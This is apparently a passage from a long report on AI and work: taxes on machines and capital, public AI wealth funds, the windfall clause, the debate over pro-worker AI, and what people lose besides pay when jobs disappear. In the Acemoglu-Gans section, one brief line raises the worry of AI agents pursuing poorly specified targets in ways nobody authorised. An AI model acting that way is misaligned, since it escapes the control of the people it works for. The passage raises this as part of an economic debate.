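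The simplest version of such a problem keeps the earlier assumption that equal percentage rises in income add equally to wellbeing. If people value each year about 2 percent less than the year before, the government should take 2 percent of the machines' value each year. Suppose the machines are worth 100 and return 20 percent a year. A 2 percent tax raises 2 in the first year, and the stock grows by 18 percent a year. A 10 percent tax raises 10 in the first year, but the stock grows by only 10 percent a year. After about 23 years the lower tax raises more each year than the higher one, and the gap keeps growing. A patient government would choose the lower rate, but a barista who lost her job in the first year might reasonably vote for the higher one.

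Taxing automated labour sounds more direct, but the law would have to define it. If a café chain replaces a cashier with a touchscreen, the tax office can count one lost job. A new chain that opens with no staff has replaced nobody, so it would pay nothing and gain an advantage over the chain that still employs people. Widening the tax to all machines that could do a person's work would also cover spreadsheets and dishwashers.

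Such a tax can still make sense for a time. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in 2022 that it is best to tax robots while workers who can no longer change occupation are still in the labour force, and to stop once they have retired. The $30 tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is instead meant to charge each firm for the customers it makes its rivals lose.

A tax on profits works much like a public stake in every company. Suppose a café buys a machine for $100 that brings in $110 a year later, and the government takes 25 percent of profits but lets the café deduct the whole cost at once. The deduction saves the café $25, so it pays $75 for the machine and keeps $82.50 of the $110 after tax. Its return is 10 percent, the same as without the tax, so it has no reason to invest less. The government has in effect put up a quarter of the money and received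 a quarter of the proceeds.

It has also earned only 10 percent. If machines in a competitive economy earned no more than an ordinary return, this tax would give the public only what it could have earned by investing the same money itself. To raise more than that, a government has to tax the ordinary return as well, which does discourage investment.

### A worldwide tax on capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that if machines replace labour and the rich do not become unusually generous, a steeply progressive tax on capital or its income is essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme. The people who start with the most wealth can save the largest share of their income, and they earn the best returns. Once wages no longer offset this advantage, even a small difference in saving leads to an enormous gap in wealth over decades.

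They want the tax to be global because capital could move more easily than it does now. A company today puts up with taxes in Germany partly because it needs German engineers. If its engineers were software, it could build its data centres and factories wherever taxes were lowest.

Taxing the returns on machines could greatly slow growth. Suppose machines return 20 percent a year, their owners reinvest everything left after tax, and a government takes a quarter of the return and spends it on people. The stock of machines then grows by 15 percent a year. After thirty years it is 66 times its original size, nearly three quarters less than the 237 times it would have reached without the tax.

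How much the lost growth matters depends on what the growth was for. In the taxed economy, the government collects almost three times the value of the original machines in the thirtieth year alone. In the untaxed one, the owners have more machines but nobody else has received anything. Someone who wants the money for a distant purpose, such as cures that need enormous laboratories, could still prefer the larger stock of machines. But lost growth is a weak argument against taxing owners who never mean to spend their wealth.

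The more serious objection is that capital would move abroad. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large multinationals at 15 percent or more, which shows that governments can cooperate on this. But in January 2026, after pressure from Washington, they exempted American multinationals from the main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American. A global tax on capital would have to be much higher than 15 percent, and the United States would have to stay in despite having the most to lose.

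Governments have some leverage even without a treaty. A data centre needs land, power and permits, and a finished one can't be moved quickly. A country can also tax sales within its borders wherever the seller keeps its computers, so companies could avoid the tax only by giving up their customers there. This leverage is strong for the United States or the European Union but much weaker for a small country.

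### Who would control the money?

The companies have an obvious interest in making these offers, since a firm that fears nationalisation, or a tax of half its stock, would prefer a milder plan. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, point out that both companies outlined these plans while preparing to sell shares to the public. Self-interest does not make the proposals bad. Public wealth funds were a respectable idea long before any AI company took them up, and Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* judged OpenAI's plan more comprehensive than anything public policymakers had produced. But because the companies have a stake in the outcome, somebody else should set the amounts.

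Political control of the fund also has dangers. Under Sanders's bill, the president would appoint the fund's seven board members and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants them to use the fund's votes to block harmful developments, including decisions that would cost many people their jobs. A president with other aims could use the same votes to make AI companies spy on opponents or give contracts to friends.

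The votes might also give the government less control than Sanders hopes. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the trust chooses most of the directors. Unless Congress changed such arrangements, a government with half of the ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of the general vote.

A government that owned half of every leading AI company would also profit from the companies it regulates. If officials delayed a dangerous model and share prices fell by 10 percent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, about $2,000 for each American, and opponents of the delay would surely cite that loss. Japan's finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, and Japan was slow to restrict smoking indoors. Even Anthropic's fund, which will hold almost only Anthropic shares, gives the charities that come to depend on it a reason to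 want the company to grow.

Norway avoids much of this because its fund invests only outside the country and may not own more than 10 percent of any company, so the government gains little by favouring one firm. An American fund on the same lines could hold small stakes in a wide range of companies, including foreign ones. Unlike the fund Sanders proposes, it would not have the power to block harmful developments, but Congress could do that by passing laws.

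Dividends are also vulnerable to ordinary budget politics. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend from about $2,000 to about $1,000 because the state was short of money. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the state could pay a dividend only if lawmakers approved the money each time. Alaskans complained about the cut but did not receive the other half.

### People in countries without AI companies

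Almost all of these plans are limited to one country. Sanders and Trump speak of Americans. OpenAI says the solutions must be global, as The Decoder notes, but it proposes a national fund for citizens. Anthropic's purpose refers to humanity, and its fund could pay people anywhere, though Anthropic has not said that it will.

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares the benefits of AI through trade. He hopes it could also help developing countries, for instance by jointly approving new medicines. A drug that cures malaria could do more good than any dividend. But he proposes no money for people abroad who lose their wages, only cooperation between governments on economic policy.

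Poor countries have usually grown richer by offering cheap labour to foreign factories. If machines are cheaper than those workers, Bangladesh can no longer catch up that way. Its government could tax payments to foreign AI companies. If Bangladeshi businesses spent 5 percent of the country's output on foreign AI and the government taxed that spending at 10 percent, it would raise about $2.3 billion, or $13 a person. The tax might also provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on digital companies in 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

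*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known proposal that includes everyone. It suggests that AI companies sign a binding promise, well before they are hugely profitable, to give away part of any profits that are extreme relative to world output, for the benefit of humanity. In one illustration, a company gives nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

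World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the obligation would begin at profits of $120 billion. A company that earned $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion, or ten cents for each person on Earth. A company that earned $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion, or $31 a person. If world output grew tenfold, a company that earned a tenth of it would owe about $21.7 trillion, or $2,650 a person. This is more than twice the World Bank's upper limit on average income for a low-income country.

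O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might agree because the promise costs little when such profits are unlikely. It could also win over employees and governments, and make a government less likely to seize the company later. They argue that American company law would permit the promise, since judges give directors wide freedom over donations.

No leading AI company has signed a windfall clause, and one that did could escape it by moving profits into an affiliate that hadn't signed, reinvesting so much that it reported little profit, or renegotiating once the promise became expensive. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped what its investors could earn and sent everything above the cap to its nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap. In exchange, the nonprofit got ordinary shares, plus a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

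Governments are unlikely to fill the gap unprompted. Rich countries gave $212 billion in aid in 2024, about 0.33 percent of their national income and less than half of the 0.7 percent target that the United Nations set in 1970. If their income grew tenfold and they gave the same share of it, aid would come to about $310 a year for each person outside the high-income countries, while the same growth could fund $120,000 for each American adult.

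## Should AI be steered towards helping workers instead of replacing them?

The plans for funds, dividends and new taxes are meant for an economy in which wages shrink. Other proposals aim to keep people's work valuable, so that wages can go on distributing much of what the economy makes. Their supporters reject full automation as the goal. They argue that companies have chosen to build AI that replaces people, and could instead build more AI that makes people better at their jobs.

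Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give the fullest version of this answer in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. Acemoglu and Johnson shared the Nobel prize in economics, and Autor is a labour economist at MIT. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities", a test that most technologies fail.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

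About 161,000 people in the United States inspect and repair aircraft, and their median pay was $79,000 in 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might give these workers.

The Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and heat sensors. It gives the wearer step-by-step instructions, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. The planes might be just as safe, but the airline would have no reason to keep paying $79,000 for knowledge it no longer needed.

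The Assistant is for trained mechanics, who send it photographs and test results from the hangar. It suggests what to check next, fills in the safety paperwork and gives them practice cases. They can then take on harder repairs. Because junior mechanics can do so too, the Assistant may hold down the pay of the most experienced mechanics.

Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anybody does that work yet, so the newcomers take nothing from anyone.

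Pay depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but a guard earns around $40,000 and a controller about $145,000, mainly because almost any adult can learn the guard's job within three days. So a tool can cut people's pay by making their skill common, even if the work is just as necessary.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds.

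| Kind of technology | Example | Value of people's skill | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers faster at what they already do | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises or falls, depending on prices | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: improves an existing machine | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Rises or falls, depending on prices | Little change |
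| Automating: takes over a task | Robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less trained people do skilled tasks | Blood oxygen sensor | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Unclear |
| Task-creating: produces new skilled work | Computer networks and fibre optics in buildings | Rises | Rises |

Only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues think new tasks explain why centuries of automation haven't driven the labour share of income to zero. In 2020 that share was 60.5 percent in North America and 43.4 percent in northern Africa, though North America has automated far more. Rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

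Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of pro-worker technology is demanding enough to exclude ride-hailing apps, because the apps made a driver's knowledge of the streets nearly worthless. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 to 780,000, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the average for all workers. On these figures, drivers' combined earnings more than doubled relative to average pay. The apps didn't cause all of that growth, which began before they existed. But a technology can lower the price of a skill while raising the total income of the people who do the work, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that millions of people preferred this work to their alternatives.

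Some pro-worker tools are already in use. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has an AI assistant that suggests repairs to its technicians and has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Nobody has published data on how it affected their pay. The evidence is better for a voice chatbot that a Chinese delivery platform built in 2024 for couriers with hearing impairments, who had struggled to phone customers from outside locked buildings. These couriers had received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and they then performed better overall than couriers without hearing impairments.

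A tool's design may not determine how it affects workers. Janitors at one cleaning firm use an AI assistant that recommends products for removing stains and checks the results by camera. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this assistant potentially pro-worker, but they guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers.

### Why companies might build the wrong kind

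Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies may not buy enough tools that make workers more productive, even though a company that wants profit should buy them.

Managers may automate a job to avoid sharing profits with the person who does it. Suppose a café chain pays its coffee roaster $30 an hour because she would be hard to replace, although she could earn only $20 elsewhere. A machine can do her job for $25 an hour. If the chain uses it, the chain gains $5 an hour and she loses $10. Together they are $5 worse off, because the machine costs $25 and frees up labor worth only $20. Research by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggests that firms do aim automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

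The makers of AI have their own reasons to favour replacing workers. The large firms know how to sell automation, and start-ups build what the large firms will buy. Many AI researchers also see a machine that outperforms people at everything as the highest goal of their field.

Acemoglu and colleagues admit that they rely on anecdotes and that no authoritative estimates exist of how much useful AI goes unbuilt because of market failures. In the abstract of the Brookings version, they write that these failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

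Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the payroll study of young workers, had blamed the field's ambitions four years earlier in *The Turing Trap* (2022). In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine's answers could pass for a human's. Researchers have aimed at human-like machines ever since, and Brynjolfsson thinks this leads them to copy work people already do. If every job in ancient Greece had been automated, he argues, the Greeks would have had plenty of clay pots and leisure but no antibiotics or aeroplanes, because nobody there was making those.

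That example is less persuasive now that the leading laboratories want to automate research, since a machine that replaced inventors could develop antibiotics too. Brynjolfsson's other argument has held up better. He argues that workers can demand a share of a company's earnings as long as it needs them, but people whom machines can replace come to depend on whoever controls the machines.

### Why help people if machines will soon catch up?

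Acemoglu and colleagues think that helping is technically easier than replacing. A system that works alone has to be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope improves a doctor's diagnosis even though it can't make one. Epoch's hand-graded tests in November 2026 support this, since no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task. But this may change, since agents are improving fast. A system also doesn't have to be flawless if its mistakes do little damage, which may be why so many companies already use mediocre chatbots to answer customers.

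Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is close, but Altman and Pachocki's plans for an automated researcher suggest that OpenAI disagrees. Tools that help workers could be worth building even if OpenAI is right. Suppose a tool costs $10,000 per mechanic and adds $5,000 a year to the value of her work. It would pay for itself in two years, so it would be worth building even if machines could do her job better than she could in five. Tools that need a decade of investment are harder to justify.

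### What governments could do

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies, some of which use the government's buying power. Public insurance pays for 43 percent of American health care, about $2.1 trillion a year, and taxpayers fund 92 percent of school spending. Officials could, for instance, reimburse clinics for care that nurse practitioners give with the help of AI. A 2009 law set a precedent by using payments and penalties to raise the share of hospitals with electronic health records from about 10 percent to nearly all in under a decade. But pro-worker AI would be harder for officials to identify than electronic records were, which is one reason Acemoglu and colleagues want more AI experts in government.

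They would also fund suitable research through grants and prize competitions. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024. They think this is enough to make a difference, although it is less than 2 percent of what companies now spend on data centres.

Other policies would make replacing people less profitable. American taxes fall more heavily on wages than on software. If a worker costs $16 an hour before tax and software for the same job costs $18, a 25 percent tax on the worker and a 5 percent tax on the software raise those costs to $20 and $18.90, so the firm buys the software. Brynjolfsson similarly compares two companies that each earn $1 billion with AI, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The second pays no payroll tax and has no workers to pay income tax.

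Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that ideal tax rates would raise American employment by about 4 percent, or roughly six million jobs. They estimated that the labour share would rise by less than one percentage point, a small part of the eleven points it has lost since 2000.

The remaining proposals are stricter antitrust enforcement, a say for workers in how employers use AI, legal rights over one's own expertise, and looser rules on who may do licensed work. Looser rules would let nurses with good tools do more of what doctors do. That is good for nurses and patients, but many doctors would not call it pro-worker.

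### Agents that people can work with

If companies did want to help workers, engineers would have to solve problems that matter much less when the aim is to replace workers. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, propose a research programme on these problems. Similarly, Wang, Yang and colleagues complain in *Position* that research on coding agents leaves people out. According to *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), the usual benchmarks measure how well such agents perform alone, not how well they work with a programmer.

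Unger and Narayanan want "white box agents", which show their working. Suppose an agent values a house at $400,000. If it gives only the number, a surveyor can accept it or start again. If it also lists the five comparable sales it used and its assumption that the roof is sound, a surveyor who has seen the roof can correct just that assumption.

To train AI that helps workers, developers need records of how people reach a result as well as the result itself. Programmers have published enormous numbers of these records in public code repositories, which preserve each revision of a program. Lawyers and doctors have nothing comparable. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs in machine code that people can't easily read. In that world, programmers could not have checked or changed the work halfway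 through, and the agents would have replaced them instead of extending what they could do.

But the same records could be used to train a replacement. Companies are already collecting them in many occupations, often to automate the work, and Unger and Narayanan cite Meta's study of its own employees as an example. Acemoglu and colleagues object to this practice because few people would willingly train an apprentice whose purpose was to take their job. A white-box agent for surveyors would need much the same data, so it matters a lot whether surveyors can set conditions on how that data is used.

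Unger and Narayanan also want agents fast enough for real-time work. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes every time you asked a question, you would stop having conversations and start handing over whole jobs. An electrician standing at an open fuse box can't wait that long. Fast models tend to be less clever, so engineers are trying to combine fast and slow systems. In a project by the Stanford SALT Lab, one system reacts within a time limit while another plans at length, and the fast one uses the planner's unfinished output as it arrives. Pike's *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* describes voice models from the company Thinking Machines that work in slices of 200 milliseconds, so they can listen while they talk, and that can pass difficult questions to slower, smarter models.

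This would make AI much better at helping the electrician, but also better at replacing call centre staff, who have to answer at once.

### What happens when the price halves

In *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who writes about the economics of AI, argues that the effect on workers depends on the economy, not the tool. Tadepalli accepts that taking over a worker's task differs from making the worker faster at it. But how many workers a firm needs also depends on how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper.

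Suppose a workshop employs 100 people who each make 10 chairs a month, 1,000 in all. A new tool doubles what each person can make, and the price of a chair halves. If sales rise by 50 percent, the workshop needs 75 workers to make 1,500 chairs at 20 per person, and 25 people lose their jobs. If sales triple, it needs 150 workers to make 3,000 chairs. Sales have to double for employment to stay the same.

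The numbers would be the same if the tool were a machine that took over half the steps in making a chair. So we can't tell how many people will have jobs from whether a tool helps workers or replaces them.

Tadepalli gives good real examples. Fertiliser doesn't do any of a farm worker's tasks, but it reduced the number of workers farms needed, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job but helped tellers for years, because demand for bank branches rose. Tellers were worse off only once customers began banking on their iPhones and stopped needing branches. One of Tadepalli's readers added that spreadsheets made accountants faster and demand for accounting grew, whereas word processors made typists faster and the typing pool disappeared.

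Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They conclude only tentatively that a search tool that helps American patent examiners find similar inventions is pro-worker. If examiners use the time it saves to make deeper comparisons, their skill becomes more valuable. If they just do the same work faster, the patent office may need fewer of them. Tadepalli objects that nobody can award a research grant on that basis. He thinks the policies on taxes, antitrust and workers' rights are coherent, but he regards them as redistribution under another name.

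His argument is stronger for the number of jobs than for pay, because a tool can change which skills a job needs regardless of demand. If the Automator made aircraft repairs so cheap that airlines ordered three times as many, there might be 50 percent more mechanics, but they would be untrained workers, and airlines would pay them less.

Demand also affects chair makers' jobs only while each chair needs some human work. If a machine can make chairs without human work, the workshop needs no chair makers, however many chairs it sells. Tadepalli is right about the tools people use today, but the closer a technology gets to full automation, the more its effect on workers depends on the technology itself.

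### Whose objectives?

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the definition. An expert is valuable partly because few people can do what she does, so a tool that extends many people's abilities will often make those abilities cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore put expertise-levelling tools in the doubtful category. Gans replies that schools do the same thing. Scribes did well when few people could read and write, but nobody now thinks universal education was bad for workers.

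Gans would start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution, and he finds it hard to connect any such failure to the nine policies. His complaint is a little unfair to the argument about taxes, which identifies a specific distortion and a remedy for it, but it is reasonable for the rest of the list.

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects the daily questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on X in October 2026, with Gans's answer to each. Acemoglu's first question was whether the danger comes from superintelligence or from "distorted intelligence", meaning agents that chase poorly specified targets in ways nobody authorised. He had also written in an article that people who worry whether AI follows human objectives should ask "Which humans? Whose objectives?" The leaders of AI companies have gained enormous wealth and influence, and their interests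 differ from those of American workers or people in poor countries.

Gans agrees with much of this. Somebody always chooses the score that a machine-learning system is trained to improve, and the people who rate its answers build their own judgments into the system. He adds that users may not notice these biases, and mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its models without any public convention.

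Acemoglu would confine AI to safe uses and treat it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans replies that this would stop people from finding out what AI is good for and leave experiments to a privileged few. He would deal with problems as they appear, the way societies have learned to live with people's faults.

Gans's approach suits harms that people can see and reverse. It suits the direction of technology less well if Acemoglu is right that companies get locked into what they already know how to build. The difficulty with Acemoglu's approach is that somebody has to decide which uses are safe. In his second question, he argued that if AI is even half as important as its makers claim, democratic institutions should decide its direction and experts should have less say. Voters would then choose the goals, but a majority might well prefer cheap flights to well-paid mechanics.

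### What would count as evidence

Acemoglu and colleagues would presumably take it as evidence for their view if skilled workers' pay rose after a tool arrived, or if the tool led to jobs that needed new skills. Schneider Electric could test the effect on pay by giving its assistant to a randomly chosen half of its sites and tracking pay at all of them for several years.

That wouldn't be enough for Tadepalli, because the effects he has in mind often appear in other firms and occupations. Supporters would have to label tools as pro-worker in advance and be right. A grant agency could publish forecasts of how fifty tools will change jobs and pay in every occupation they might affect, then check them five years later. If the pro-worker tools did no better than the others, the label would be worthless. Gans wants evidence of a cost that companies don't bear, and a reason to think that not bearing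 it changes what they build. The finding that firms automate jobs with unusually high pay comes closest to meeting his standard.

The payroll study provides some early but disputed evidence that the difference between replacing and helping workers matters, as Acemoglu and colleagues believe. Young workers lost ground mainly where people used Claude models to replace work instead of improving it. But people used the same models for both, which supports Tadepalli's view that the difference isn't in the technology. Acemoglu and colleagues nearly agree, since they call pro-worker AI a vision for how to use technology and not a distinct technology.

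### Is helping workers an end in itself?

Acemoglu and colleagues state in their notes that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" don't always mean the same thing, and that they discuss only the market value of skill. Measuring blood sugar once took considerable expertise, and now people with diabetes can do it cheaply at home. Nobody would take away their meters to make that expertise valuable again. A high price for skill is good because of what it brings skilled people.

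Many politicians value work for the income it brings. *A Pro-Worker AI Agenda* (Frazier, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance promised at a Paris summit in February 2025 that AI would make American workers more productive and that they would "reap the rewards with higher wages, better benefits". If income is all that matters, a dividend of the same size would do just as well, though a wage has a practical advantage. An employer pays a wage in return for something it needs, whereas Alaska's lawmakers can decide each year how much of a dividend to pay.

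Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power also introduces the question of standing. When others need a person, they have to take notice if that person refuses, complains or leaves. A dividend doesn't give people this standing, although a vote does to some extent. But the standing that comes from being needed goes mainly to people with scarce skills. It has never protected people who can't work, and the Assistant would do more for the standing of an aircraft mechanic than for that of the person who cleans the hangar.

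Acemoglu sometimes goes further. In a Gulf Times column, he argues that AI should advise people and leave decisions to them, because making decisions and living with the results gives people a sense of purpose. On that view, a mechanic who used to find the fault herself would lose some of that sense of purpose if the Automator found it for her, even if the airline kept paying her $79,000 a year.

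## What do people lose besides pay when work goes?

If a café chain automates its last branch and a public fund pays the barista her old wage for life, she might still miss the regulars, using her skill at steaming milk, and the feeling that people relied on her in the mornings. Some ethicists think that such losses are serious, that money can't make up for them, and that a fair society should care who bears them.

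In *The goods of work (other than money!)* (2016), the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog name four things people get from work besides pay. Excellence is becoming good at something, and it includes what a person makes with the skill. Social contribution is doing something useful for others. Community is doing things together at work on roughly equal terms, and recognition is being respected by others for what one does.

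A job can supply some of these goods without the others. A gravedigger who works alone knows she is useful, but she may have no company, little respect and few skills left to learn. Some bankers before the 2008 crash had skill, colleagues and status while doing work that was useless or harmful. So a weekly social club would replace only part of what the barista lost.

Gheaus and Herzog treat a good as a matter of justice if many people see it as an irreplaceable part of a good life and money can't buy it. An employer can pay to replace clothes that a job ruins, but no payment makes up for never having become good at anything. Most people also work such long hours that they have little time to find these goods elsewhere if their job offers none of them. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that while hours stay long, a just labour market has to fairly distribute the chances of finding these goods at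 work.

Libertarians reply that workers can already choose, for example by taking lower pay for a friendlier workplace. Some engineers can do that, but the worst-paid jobs are often also the dullest, and someone with children and a mortgage can't easily hold out for a better one.

Much of Gheaus and Herzog's argument depends on people having little time outside their jobs. They accept that it would be weaker if people worked far shorter hours or had a basic income. It therefore shows only that people without jobs would need to find elsewhere what jobs now provide, not that they would live badly.

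### Does it have to be a job?

Excellence is probably the easiest of the four to find outside a job. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, and people still spend years getting good at chess. Gheaus and Herzog define excellence by how a person relates to what she does, so she can still achieve it when a machine does the work better. But some skills need other people to accept the results; a surgeon, for example, can't keep operating as a hobby if her patients can choose a safer machine.

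Choirs and football teams can supply community, since their members work towards something together. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review of research on people without jobs, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) found that the unemployed don't necessarily see less of friends and family, and in some European surveys were more sociable than average. They give up clubs and expensive outings largely because they are short of money, a problem a full income would fix.

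Recognition is harder to provide, because it depends on what other people admire. In one American poll, 67 percent of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Parents and volunteers get some respect for their unpaid work, but a barista who lost her job couldn't change her neighbours' opinions by herself.

Contributing to other people's lives may be the hardest to replace. People already do a great deal for one another without pay, from raising children to running youth clubs. But a food bank volunteer is useful partly because the food bank would be short-handed without her. If robots could sort and deliver the food better, she would be there mainly for her own benefit. She could still do things where it matters who does them, such as visiting a friend in hospital.

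How much someone would miss the goods of work other than pay depends on what she cares about. According to *Good Work*, a reply to Gheaus and Herzog, most people value work, and the self-fulfilment they find in it, only if they want to devote part of their lives to others. If so, much of what people value in the other goods depends on contributing to others, which is also the good that full automation threatens most.

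### Is work a cost?

Economists usually describe work as a burden. Adam Smith called it "toil and trouble", and in the standard model a worker gives up an hour of leisure for an hour's pay. In that model, a barista who stops working but has a lifelong income gains forty free hours a week and loses nothing.

In *Automation and Well-Being*, the economist Spencer (2022) argues that this describes both work and leisure poorly. The model counts all time outside work as leisure, so it treats an unemployed man's empty afternoon as something he chose. It also takes people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but a sweatshop job still harms someone who chooses it because there is nothing better, and people often learn to put up with bad jobs.

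Economists can reasonably reply that their model requires only the last hour of work to be a burden, and Spencer grants part of this. The barista might enjoy her first 15 hours each week, dislike the other 25, and stop at 40 because another hour isn't worth the money. An economist could then count the loss of those 15 enjoyable hours against automation, but comparing her dividend with her old wage leaves them out.

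Catholic teaching on work starts from the worker rather than the product. In his 1981 letter to the whole Church, *Laborem Exercens*, Pope John Paul II wrote that work is "for man" and not man "for work". On this view, a job gets its dignity from the person doing it, so a cleaner's work has as much as a scientist's. He held that people transform themselves through work and become "more a human being". He saw technology as an ally that becomes almost an enemy when it displaces workers.

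He based this on the Book of Genesis, so a reader who doesn't share his faith may want other reasons. He also defined work very broadly, as any human activity that people can recognise as work, and he mentioned women who run homes and bring up children, often without recognition. By that definition, people would still work after full automation ended wages. For example, a parent at home living on a dividend would still be working.

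The Vatican opposes replacing workers with AI, and its 2025 note on the technology, *Antiqua et nova*, repeats Pope Francis's line that "the goal should not be that technological progress increasingly replaces human work". Mechanize's founders want almost exactly what the Vatican opposes. The Vatican also complains that AI already deskills workers, subjects them to surveillance and makes them keep up with machines. In its view, a person without work has lost something important but is worth no less, because human lives have value whatever they produce.

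### A town without work

The most famous evidence about life without work comes from a study, published in 1933, of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed around 1930. About three-quarters of the 478 families were living on unemployment relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel collected family budgets and diaries, and timed people walking down the main street.

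The villagers did less with their free time, even though they had more of it than ever. Library loans fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. Men dawdled in the street, while women, who still had households to run, walked faster. Most families were resigned rather than angry. But they were also very poor, because relief paid much less than the factory had, so the study can't show how much of the apathy came from losing work rather than money.

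Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. The psychologist David Fryer put more weight on money, because people who can't pay their bills can't plan their lives. A study of unemployed Australians tested both ideas. Financial strain best predicted their wellbeing. Status, structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed them only once, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

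Later researchers have followed the same people over time. In 1998 Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann reported that when German men lost their jobs, their life satisfaction fell by much more than the drop in income could explain. Factory closures provide better evidence because a closing factory lays off healthy and unhealthy workers alike. In a Danish study that Chan and colleagues review, people who lost their jobs this way were 79 percent more likely to die that year, and still 11 percent more likely twenty years later. A 79 percent increase would raise 3 deaths per 1,000 people to about 5. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so unemployment benefits did not remove the danger.

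Some researchers found that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day, on average, as people with jobs, because they spend more time on things they enjoy. But they are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. That fits the ethicists' argument, since enjoyable free time doesn't supply respect or a sense of being useful.

### People who could stop

Most retired people do fine without work. Over 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people into retirement, well-being changed little for about 70 percent, dipped and then recovered for 25 percent, and improved for 5 percent. The study included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have left out some of those who did worst.

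Memory and other mental abilities decline faster after people retire. Researchers have good evidence that retirement is part of the cause, because the decline varies with countries' retirement rules. On average, retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose, though people who leave exhausting jobs in which they had little say often gain some.

Choice seems to explain much of the difference between retirement and unemployment. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel they had to stop working because of illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care. They report worse health and wellbeing than people who wanted to retire, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. Similarly, mothers at home who would rather have a job do worse than those who want to be at home, and worse than mothers who work for the money but would rather be at home.

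In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 percent of lottery winners kept working. Many of the Swedish winners probably still needed a wage, since their average prize was just under $400,000, which would yield only about $16,000 a year at 4 percent. But the average prize in one American study was $7.2 million. The winners there who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, enough for about $208,000 a year at the same rate, so money can't have been their only reason. Many Swedish winners did cut their hours or take a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time.

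### A thousand dollars a month

Lottery players may not be typical, and researchers can't choose who wins. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran a more careful test, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 percent.

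People who got the payments worked one or two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. The share who were working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower in the September 2025 revision of OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper*, compared with 2.0 points in the first version. Without the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's, but with the payments they were still about $9,600 ahead.

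Recipients filled in time diaries on their phones. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise or job hunting. Their jobs didn't get better. They reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but the gain had disappeared by the second.

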